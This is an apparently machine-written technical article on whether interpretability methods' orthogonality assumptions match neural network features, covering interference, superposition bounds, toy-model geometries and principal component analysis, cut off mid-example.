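# Orthogonality assumptions in interpretability and whether learned features respect them

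## What it means for features to be orthogonal

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. For each input or token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called an activation, which can have several thousand entries in a large language model. The individual entries, called neurons, are often hard to interpret on their own, so most methods look for directions instead. They describe the activation as a sum of arrows in a high-dimensional space, each representing a property of the input, such as the text being in French.

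Some of these methods, most famously principal component analysis, force the directions they find to be orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. Others, chiefly sparse autoencoders, use far more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be orthogonal. Whether a network's own features are orthogonal is an empirical question that no method can settle if its design fixes the answer in advance.

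### The additive model

Nearly all of this work starts from one simple picture, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in the form most researchers now use. A feature is a property of the input, with a value that varies from input to input. Feature number i has a fixed vector wᵢ, its feature direction. When the feature has the value fᵢ, the activation h contains fᵢ copies of that vector, and the contributions of all the features add up:

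h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + … = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

The features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that people tend to conflate two assumptions. One is that the activation is a sum of this kind. The other is that each value can be read back linearly, meaning that for each feature there is some vector whose dot product with the activation returns the value, up to a small error. This vector is the feature's readout direction, and the definitions don't require it to equal the feature direction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a language model paused partway through "The keys on the table …". One vector tests whether the subject is plural, and another, added to the activation, pushes the model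 towards "are" and away from "is".

There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", and admitted that this is slightly circular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects called features, including directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and nodes in a circuit. It helps to use "feature" for the property of the input and "feature direction" for the vector in the model.

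Whether the additive model fits also depends on the choice of features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes OthelloGPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear readouts for "black disc" against "white disc" were only 62–75% accurate, while those for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. The survey also collects cases where a single direction seems to be the wrong shape, such as days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. So the additive model is an assumption about particular features at a particular layer, and a fairly good one for many of them.

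### Angles, and an example at 60 degrees

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A space with d dimensions can contain at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and d such vectors of length one form an orthonormal basis. A dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct activations. If it has more than d directions, it is overcomplete, and at least two of its directions are not orthogonal to each other.

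Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal, so a small cosine between two features is informative only relative to the value expected by chance. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, gives the typical size of the cosine between random directions as 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016, so a measured cosine of 0.02 is not evidence that training separated the two features.

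Now take two features in two dimensions, with directions

w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866).

Both have length one, the angle between them is 60 degrees, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Suppose the first feature has the value 2 and the second the value 1. The activation is

h = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.5, 0.866) = (2.5, 0.866).

The obvious way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. This gives h·w₁ = 2.5 and h·w₂ = 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.0. The true values are 2 and 1, so the first reading is 25% too high and the second is double the true value.

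The reading along w₁ is f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂). Since w₁·w₂ is 0.5, this is the correct value plus an error of half the other feature's value. This error is called interference, or cross-talk. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes the general case using the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of feature directions. Each feature reads out independently if every off-diagonal entry (here, w₁·w₂) is zero; otherwise, those entries mix the features.

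Feature values can still be recovered when the feature directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes out the reading for an arbitrary readout vector v, where each other feature j adds an interference term fⱼ(v·wⱼ). To keep interference small, the readout direction for one feature must overlap little with the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues draw two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap but whose values can be read perfectly with two other vectors. The same is possible in the 60-degree example, and the section on linear probes works out the readout directions.

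### What right angles would provide

If w₂ had been (0, 1), the activation would have been (2, 1) and the plain dot products would have been 2 and 1. Orthogonality helps more in a real network, where a researcher who has found one feature direction has usually not found the others. The researcher can still measure that feature with a dot product if its direction is orthogonal to the rest, but if the directions overlap, the correct way to measure it depends on which other features there are.

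Overlap between features also affects editing. Suppose a researcher tries to delete the first feature by removing everything that lies along w₁, which sets the first coordinate to zero. In the orthogonal version this leaves (0, 1), with the second feature intact. In the 60-degree version it leaves (0, 0.866), and the reading along w₂ falls to 0.75, so the edit has also removed a quarter of the second feature. Subtracting exactly 2w₁ would remove only the first feature, but the researcher would have to know that its value is 2, and the reading along w₁ is 2.5. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes the general point that when features compete for the same directions, modifying one perturbs others.

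Researchers often report how much of the variance in a set of activations lies along each direction. When the directions aren't orthogonal, these amounts can add up to more than the total. If the two values in the example vary independently across inputs, each with a variance of 1, the total variance of the activations is 2. The variance along w₁ is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, because some of the second feature's variation lies along w₁, and the variance along w₂ is also 1.25. Together they add up to 2.5. If w₁ and w₂ were orthogonal, the variance along each would be 1. Variances along the directions of an orthonormal basis always add up to the total, even when the feature values are correlated.

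All of these benefits presuppose that the ordinary dot product is the right measure of angle inside a network, which is open to dispute.

### A neuron can mix features whose directions are orthogonal

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, are common. They can occur even when feature directions are orthogonal, if those directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes, so their presence does not imply that the directions overlap.

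If two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). With the feature values 2 and 1 again, the activation becomes (0.707, 2.121). The first number is proportional to the difference between the two values and the second to their sum, so neither value can be recovered from one neuron alone. The two directions are still at right angles, though, and dot products with them still return exactly 2 and 1. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to distinguish polysemanticity, which depends on the coordinate axes, from overlap between feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

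Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, makes the same distinction, partly out of frustration with research proposals that ignore it. Superposition usually means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so no orthogonal transformation can give every feature its own axis. When features are merely rotated away from the neurons, a single rotation aligns them again. Chan doesn't demonstrate polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real model, and expects superposition to account for a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers see. The distinction still matters for choosing a method, because a technique that searches for the right rotation can fully separate the features only if they are not in superposition.

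There is some reason to expect neurons to line up with features in certain layers. Elhage and colleagues call a basis "privileged" when the architecture treats its axes specially, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each entry separately. A transformer's residual stream, the running vector that the layers read from and write to, does not have a privileged basis, so there is no particular reason to expect its axes to line up with features.

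Definitions of superposition differ on whether the 60-degree pair counts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover the values. Two overlapping features in two dimensions can meet this definition as part of a larger set, but they don't meet the definition of Elhage and colleagues, which requires more features than dimensions. The rotated pair meets neither definition.

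### Orthogonal, uncorrelated, independent

Writers in this field often call features "independent", and the word can stand for at least three different claims:

- The feature directions are orthogonal, so wᵢ·wⱼ = 0. This concerns the geometry of one layer.
- The feature values are uncorrelated. This concerns the data: across many inputs, a high value of one feature does not go with a high or low value of the other.
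- Changing one feature leaves the other alone. This concerns what happens in the network after an intervention.

Svozil states explicitly that perpendicular directions guarantee only that there is no cross-talk when features are read by dot product. They do not make two concepts logically unrelated, or statistically or causally independent.

Features can have orthogonal directions even when their values are correlated. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress four synthetic features into two dimensions and recover them. The features came in two pairs, and the features in a pair were always either both zero or both nonzero. The networks gave the two features in each pair orthogonal directions. In a larger version, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, each set formed a nearly orthogonal basis. This makes sense if interference is harmful, since features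 that are active together are the ones that would interfere with each other.

But the correlation between two features does not determine the angle between their directions. Using word statistics from real text, Prieto and colleagues found that co-occurring words share directions, so that "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". Uncorrelated features can also overlap when there are too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal. Five independent features in the toy networks can settle into a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Levine calculates that if two neighbouring features both have the value 1, the dot product with either feature's direction is 1.31 instead of 1.

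It is easy to confuse the correlation between two features with the angle between their directions. In its idealised case, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) contrasts a second feature that is uncorrelated with the feature of interest and one whose direction is not orthogonal to it, but a feature can be both. The paper is still right that a second direction that is not orthogonal to the first shears the cloud of activations, so the line that best separates "true" from "false" examples is no longer perpendicular to the direction of the feature of interest.

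When features are orthogonal, changing one doesn't change the readings along the others' directions in the same layer, but its effect on the rest of the network can still depend on the others. For example, suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, f₁ + f₂ − 2), where f₁ and f₂ are the features' values. Raising f₁ from 0 to 2 doesn't change the neuron's output when f₂ is 0, but raises it from 0 to 2 when f₂ is 2.

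*Parasite Features* (2026), which studies how causal analyses of networks can go wrong, treats this sort of independence as hard to define but offers two sufficient conditions, neither of which involves the angle between the directions. The first is that the two directions concern unrelated aspects of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that moving along one direction does not shift the decision boundary set by the other.

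### What the methods assume

A method can output orthogonal directions without implying that the network's own directions are orthogonal. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) presents a way to find a concept direction that works across different kinds of text. The method splits the direction for each kind of text into a shared part and a remainder exactly orthogonal to it. The paper calls this split an idealisation and does not assume that the true directions have that form. It uses the orthogonality constraint to decide which part counts as shared.

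In other work, the search procedure imposes orthogonality. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for groups of features by adjusting an orthogonal matrix, so the subspaces it returns are perpendicular regardless of the data. As Lee and colleagues describe it, distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activation, then swaps part of the rotated vector between two inputs. The researcher chooses the size of that part beforehand.

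The number of directions matters as much as the angles between them. Shi and colleagues note that principal component analysis returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. It therefore cannot give each feature its own direction when features outnumber dimensions, which is the main argument for using sparse autoencoders instead.

| Method | Right angles between directions | Directions allowed in d dimensions |
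|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis of activations | Imposed | At most d |
| Singular value decomposition of a weight matrix | Imposed, separately on the input side and the output side | At most the smaller dimension of the matrix |
| Linear probes | Left free | One or more per labelled property, with no upper limit |
| Concept removal by orthogonal projection | Imposed between the deleted part and the rest | Up to d deleted |
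| Subspace search with a learned rotation | Imposed between subspaces | d in total, divided among the subspaces |
| Sparse autoencoders | Left free | Usually many more than d |
| Sparse autoencoders with a penalty on overlap | Encouraged | Usually many more than d |

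## How more features than dimensions get arranged

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, some of the feature directions must overlap. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these overlaps can be very small. Whether training makes them small depends on how often the features are active and which ones tend to occur together.

### How small the overlaps can be

A sparse autoencoder for a small language model might have roughly 65,536 directions of length one in 2,304 dimensions. If the directions are random, the cosines between them follow a roughly normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.021. The largest of the 65,535 cosines between one direction and the others is usually a little over four standard deviations above zero, so a direction's nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.09. Over all 2.1 billion pairs, the largest cosine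 is about 0.13. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a dictionary is called its coherence. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) studies how extreme angles between random directions are distributed.

A careful arrangement can do better than a random one, but only up to a point. Shi and colleagues prove that for n directions of length one in d dimensions, the squared cosines, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least

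n(n − d)/d.

The proof uses the Gram matrix of the directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them can be nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries, and its minimum is n²/d, reached when the d eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least n(n − d)/d. In the example this minimum is about 1.8 million, or 27.4 per direction.

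Averaging over the pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound, a lower limit on the coherence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a study of trained overcomplete dictionaries, states it as

coherence ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))),

which is 0.0205 here. The same paper proves a version for readout directions that differ from the feature directions. It requires only that each readout return exactly 1 for its own feature.

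Meeting the Welch bound exactly is difficult because every pair of directions must have the same absolute cosine. Fickus (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, gives two examples that do meet it, three directions at 120 degrees in a plane and the four corners of a tetrahedron. *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* calls a set a "Grassmannian frame" if it has the smallest coherence possible for its size, whether or not it reaches the bound. For sets of more than d(d + 1)/2 directions, *The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022) gives a slightly higher floor of 1/√d. In 2,304 dimensions, that floor would be 0.0208 and would apply above about 2.7 million directions.

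Random directions have almost as little average overlap as the best arrangement. Their squared cosines add up to about 28.4 per direction, against a minimum of 27.4. Their largest overlap is much worse, at 0.13 against a lower bound of 0.0205. So neither a low average cosine nor a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.09 is evidence that training has pushed a dictionary's directions apart.

### What small overlaps add up to

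Even cosines as small as 0.02 can add up, because each reading collects interference from every active feature. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, approximate the variance of this interference as the number of active features times the mean square of their values times the mean squared cosine between directions. If 100 features are active, each with the value 1, and the directions are random, the interference has a standard deviation of about √100 × 0.021, or 0.21, where 0.021 is the root-mean-square cosine.

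The reading for an active feature then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Readings for the 65,436 inactive features vary around 0 by the same amount, and about 540 of them will exceed 0.5 by chance. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore report more than five false features for every true one. Raising the threshold to 0.87 leaves about one false report but misses roughly a quarter of the active features. With only 10 active features, the standard deviation falls to 0.066, and practically no inactive feature reaches 0.5.

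These figures assume that the overlaps have random signs and partly cancel. If they all had the same sign, 99 other active features with cosines of 0.0205 would shift a reading by 2, twice the feature's own value.

Without sparsity, a linear decoder could not accurately recover this many features. If all 65,536 features varied independently with equal variance, the interference in a plain dot product would have, on average, at least 27.4 times the variance of the feature itself. Shi and colleagues show that better-chosen readout directions greatly reduce the error, but no linear decoder can recover more than d/n of the total variance (the number of dimensions divided by the number of features), which is 3.5% here.

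### How many active features a decoder can recover

Before asking how to recover the feature values, one can ask whether the activation determines them at all. A standard result, usually credited to David Donoho and Michael Elad, gives a sufficient condition in terms of the coherence μ. If fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

features are active, no other set of feature values that is equally sparse or sparser produces the same activation.

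Suppose two different sets, each with at most k active features, gave the same activation. Their difference would be a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. Let c be the weight that is largest in absolute value. The dot product of the sum with c's direction is also zero, so the other directions, of which there are at most 2k − 1, must together cancel c. Each contributes at most μ|c|, so they can cancel it only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1, which means that k is at least ½(1 + 1/μ).

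In the running example, the condition guarantees uniqueness for up to 24 active features if the dictionary meets the Welch bound, but only 4 if the directions are random, with a coherence of 0.13. The condition is very conservative because it treats every pair of directions like the worst pair. Any 2,304 random directions are linearly independent with probability one, so in principle up to 1,152 active features have a unique explanation. Finding that explanation is harder, as is finding it reliably when there is noise.

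Low coherence doesn't rule out collisions when more features are active. Shi and colleagues point out that the three directions at 120 degrees are as spread out as three directions in a plane can be, yet they add up to zero. If all three features have the same value, the activation matches that of an empty input, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

The width a layer needs also depends on the decoder. Garg and colleagues consider a decoder with one fixed readout direction per feature, which must recover every feature's value to within a tolerance ε for every combination of k active features. They prove that a width proportional to k² log n is enough for n features at a fixed tolerance. Their construction uses random directions with a coherence below ε/k, so k overlaps add up to at most ε. They also prove that the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(n/k) for any choice of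 feature and readout directions, so no other construction can do much better.

The lower limit comes from the matrix of dot products between every readout direction and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 and its rank can't exceed the width, which together force some off-diagonal entries to be sizeable. The same holds for every large subset of the features, so each such subset contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that at least one readout direction picks up k other features with the same sign. When those k features are active together, that readout fails.

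A sparse solver, which searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation, needs far less width than a fixed linear readout for each feature. Basis pursuit, for example, finds the feature values that reproduce the activation exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, including random ones, it recovers every combination of k active features out of n at a width proportional to k log(n/k). With 65,536 features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies this width by about 7 and the width of Garg and colleagues' linear construction by 100. With its constants filled in and a tolerance of 0.5, the linear construction needs about 18,000 dimensions for 10 active features and 1.8 million for 100, which is far more than the 65,536 needed to give each feature its own axis.

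A solver of this kind must know all the feature directions and run an optimization for each input, which neither a neural network layer nor the one-pass encoder of a sparse autoencoder does. The next layer can take dot products, add a bias and apply a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Garg and colleagues show that for features that are either on or off, adding the bias and nonlinear function doesn't appreciably lower the required width.

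But their guarantee covers every combination of active features, even the least favourable, while a network only has to do well on the combinations that occur in its data. In the earlier calculation, 2,304 dimensions were ample for 10 active features on typical inputs, although the worst-case construction required 18,000. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) addresses this easier problem, in a model that also adds noise to the activation.

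The bounds on linear readout don't require the feature directions themselves to be nearly orthogonal, either, because the readout directions can differ from them. Garg and colleagues start with nearly orthogonal directions, then add one large shared vector to every feature direction and a different one to every readout direction. The two shared vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to everything else, so they contribute almost nothing to the readings. If each is three times as long as the original directions, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and a feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own readout. This construction makes the vectors longer. If all the vectors instead have lengths close to 1 and the tolerance is small, the feature directions must be nearly orthogonal to one another and nearly parallel to their readouts.

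### Two features in one dimension

The simplest network that gains from overlap has two features and one dimension. Shi and colleagues analyze the case where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network stores the features in opposite directions, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂ and the cosine similarity of the two directions is −1.

A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). Both estimates are exact unless both features are active, in which case h is 0 and the decoder misses both. This happens with probability p², or one input in 400 when p is 0.05. At that p, the decoder recovers about 95% of each feature's variance (R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)).

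The best linear decoder recovers exactly half of the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p) and its covariance with f₁ is p(1 − p), so the squared correlation between them is ½. Any linear decoder that reads the first feature also responds to the second. A mediocre linear probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from the activation.

When two features are rarely active together, overlapping them gives a lower expected squared error than storing one perfectly and dropping the other. If the decoder always outputs 0 for the dropped feature, the error is p, compared with 2p² for the overlapping pair. At p = 0.05, these are 0.05 and 0.005, and overlap has the lower error whenever p is below one half. If the decoder instead outputs the dropped feature's average value, the error from dropping it falls to p(1 − p), and overlap has the lower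 error only when p is below one third.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues found that training discovers such arrangements. Their toy network takes a list of feature values, compresses it into an activation h with fewer entries, and tries to rebuild the list. For feature i it computes

max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ),

which is a plain dot product with the feature's own direction, plus a bias, followed by a ReLU. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

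How a network arranges five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. If they are usually active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four of them as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is zero 90% of the time, the network stores all five in a pentagon.

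Elhage and colleagues explain this by two terms in the loss: the benefit of representing another feature and the penalty from interference. In a purely linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit once the dimensions run out, so the network does best by keeping only the leading principal components. A ReLU changes this by setting negative readings to zero. When only one feature is active, a neighbour with a negative cosine gets a negative reading, which the ReLU corrects to zero, so the overlap adds no loss. Small positive overlap adds little loss if a negative bias cancels it. The bias also shrinks the readings of active features, and in the pentagon the network compensates by making the feature vectors longer. High sparsity makes inputs with several active features rare.

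To describe how features share space, they define the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes the feature itself. For directions of length one, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines. A feature orthogonal to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and one that the network ignores has 0. In an antipodal pair each feature gets 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension.

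| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Cosines between features | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | Mixed | 3/8 |

In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities clustered at these fractions. Antipodal pairs were common across a wide range of sparsity levels. The shapes were at right angles to each other, so features in different shapes didn't interfere.

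An antipodal pair has a coherence of 1, the worst possible, but two such pairs in a plane have a total squared overlap of 4, which is the minimum, n(n − d)/d, for four directions in two dimensions. The same total can be distributed in different ways. Spreading the overlap evenly keeps the coherence low, while concentrating each direction's overlap on its opposite works well with a ReLU decoder. So even in a simple toy model, training doesn't generally minimize the largest overlap.

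Elhage and colleagues thought that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their model. The structure changes when the features are no longer identical. If one feature in a pentagon becomes rarer, the pentagon first distorts. Once that feature is about two and a half times as rare as the others, the best solution leaves it out and arranges the remaining four in two antipodal pairs.

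The regular shapes also matter less in larger models. Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, until all 10,000 were represented. The width at which this happened grew roughly in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the average number active. The width a sparse solver needs grows in the same way. The researchers could predict the loss well by treating the overlaps as random, without considering polygons. At every width they trained, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

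Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* that overlap can be the best strategy when an odd power, such as the cube, replaces the ReLU. Cubing turns an interference of 0.1 into 0.001 but leaves a correct reading of 1 unchanged. In d dimensions with cubing, orthogonal storage can reduce the loss by an amount proportional to pd, where p is the probability that a feature is active. Overlapping storage can reduce it by an amount proportional to pd³ if there are more than d³ features and p is no larger than 1/d³. The proof needs d³ directions whose largest overlap is proportional to 1/√d. Random directions have a largest overlap that is greater by a factor that grows with √(log d), so the researchers constructed the directions using finite field theory.

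### Which features share a dimension

Sparsity is one condition that lets features overlap, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general one. It calls a feature's share of the space its capacity, which is the same quantity as dimensionality, and proves that the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the average capacity is therefore at most about 0.035. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity is also the squared correlation between its value and its plain dot-product reading. This agrees with the one-dimensional example, in which each feature had half a dimension and a linear decoder recovered half of its variance.

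Their toy network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of many features, using fewer neurons than there are features. Its expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value when the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The first sum penalizes getting a feature's importance wrong, and the second penalizes overlap. A larger κ makes the first sum weigh more, so overlap becomes relatively cheap.

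Sharing dimensions is useful only when the features' kurtosis κ is above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. At or below 3, the network gives the most important features a full dimension each and ignores the rest. Above 3, features fall into three groups by importance. Those with importance of at least λ get a full dimension each, those between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ share dimensions, and the network ignores those below that range. λ takes the value at which the features' capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

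Sparse features often have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p, taking the values +1 and −1 equally often when active and 0 otherwise, its kurtosis is 1/p, so it passes the threshold of 3 when it is active less than a third of the time. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis is 20, and features share dimensions if their importance is between about a tenth of λ and λ. A feature that is never exactly zero can also pass the threshold if it occasionally takes very large values. The exact threshold is specific to this quadratic model with independent features. The optimal solution also has a different geometry, with the overlapping features in one large block instead of many small polygons.

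### Overlap that helps

All of these models use artificial features, and most assume that the features are independent. Prieto and colleagues kept Elhage and colleagues' network but trained it on word statistics from real text, so that the features are known and have realistic correlations. They removed common words such as prepositions from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and took the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. Each training example lists which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained on about 1.6 million examples, and the networks they describe have 200 to 1,000 dimensions.

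Interference between features can carry information. For example, if two words always appear together, so that f₁ = f₂, a network with one dimension can give both words the same direction, with length 0.707. When both have the value 1, the activation is 1.414, and the reading for the first word is 0.707 × 1.414 ≈ 1, which is correct. Half of that reading comes from the word itself and half from interference by the other word. No nonlinear function is needed, even though the two directions have a cosine similarity of 1.

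Real words don't co-occur this perfectly, but the same reasoning applies whenever a few patterns account for most of the variation in which words appear. Prieto and colleagues show that if the data vary in no more directions than the network has dimensions, a linear network can store the features so that the interference on each one is exactly proportional to its true value. When the data meet this condition only approximately, as in real text, some harmful interference remains, and a ReLU with a negative bias can filter it out.

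Sharing directions in this way also requires smaller weights. If the network stores each feature separately and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. They add up to only the number of dimensions if the network stores the main shared patterns instead. In the two-word example, the totals are 2 and 1, and with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, they are 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large weights, therefore favours shared directions.

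The trained networks matched this account. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. The months of the year formed a circle, like those found in real language models. The text itself has this structure, since January appears with February and December more often than with August. No two months had orthogonal directions, yet a separate linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

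The word "Christmas" shows how helpful and harmful interference combine. Given "Christmas" alone, the network reconstructs it as only 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" raise this value, and in 81% of the validation examples that contain "Christmas", interference brings the result closer to 1. When the same context appears without "Christmas", the ReLU and the negative bias keep the false value for "Christmas" low. Beatles-related words depend on context even more. The network can hardly reconstruct "Beatles" or the band members' surnames in isolation, but it reaches an R² above 0.5 on them in real passages.

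A single network can represent different words in different ways. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The months also became nearly orthogonal with fewer dimensions than the Roman numerals did, probably because the months are more frequent. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, landed in the right clusters.

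Not every circle or map comes from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, using data in which no cities were correlated. The city vectors still formed a map, because the task required the cities' coordinates. Accuracy was 98% with the full vectors, 93% with only the part that encoded the coordinates, and 22% with that part removed. The researchers don't regard this as superposition, since the coordinates are themselves features with their own directions, and the cities form a map because their coordinate values differ.

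The networks in the word experiments are simpler than a language model because they only have to reproduce their input, and their readout directions equal their feature directions. But the clusters and circles also appeared with text from a different source and in a small transformer trained to recall which words had occurred so far. Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete theory of when helpful interference outweighs filtering.

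### When to expect small overlaps

These results seem to contradict Elhage and colleagues, whose networks placed correlated features at right angles. Much of the difference comes from how the features are correlated. In the earlier experiments, two correlated features were always active together, but their values when active were independent, so the network had to store both, and overlap would have mixed them up. In the word data, each feature is either present or absent, and the presence of one word is direct evidence for another.

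The arrangement also depends on the number of dimensions available. When Elhage and colleagues put three correlated pairs into two dimensions, the network could not make the features in every pair orthogonal and placed them side by side instead. When they made the features less sparse, the two directions in a pair merged into one, which stored only the sum of the two values. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. Prieto and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in a synthetic version of the months with 12 features. The network reproduced the circle with fewer than 6 dimensions, switched to antipodal pairs between 6 and 10, and made the features orthogonal at 12.

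It is therefore reasonable to expect near-minimal overlap only between features that are sparse and weakly correlated. Many features of text are sparse, but words and topics are often strongly correlated. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" had a cosine of 0.3 in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, that would be far above the 0.09 expected between a random direction and its nearest neighbour. This arrangement could still fit the data best, and a method that forced the two directions apart would misdescribe the network.

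## Principal component analysis of activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a set of activations using orthogonal directions, ranked by how much the activations vary along each one. It needs no labels and little computation, so it is a natural first method to try on a new layer. But its directions can match all of a network's features only if those features are orthogonal, and they often fail to match even orthogonal features.

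### The procedure and its guarantee

PCA has four steps:

1. Record a layer's activations on many tokens and subtract their mean from each one.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C, the average of hhᵀ over the centred activations h. Its entry in row i and column j is the covariance between entries i and j of the activation.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning. Because C is symmetric, there is always a full set of d perpendicular eigenvectors.
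4. Rank them by eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its eigenvector.

The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A component's score on an input is its dot product with the centred activation, and the scores of different components are uncorrelated across inputs. PCA therefore requires orthogonal directions and uncorrelated scores, but a network's features need not meet either condition.

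*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) explains that PCA requires orthogonal directions largely for convenience, because this gives the problem an efficient, exact solution. PCA also ranks directions by variance, on the assumption that those with the most variance are the interesting ones.

When a researcher compresses each activation to k numbers, using the same k directions for every input, the top k principal components give the smallest mean squared error. This error equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

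This guarantee applies to the k-dimensional subspace, not to the individual axes inside it. Rotating the axes within the subspace leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that any single component is a feature.

### Two features at 60 degrees

The earlier example used the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866). If the two feature values vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance matrix is w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, with rows (1.25, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.75). Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5.

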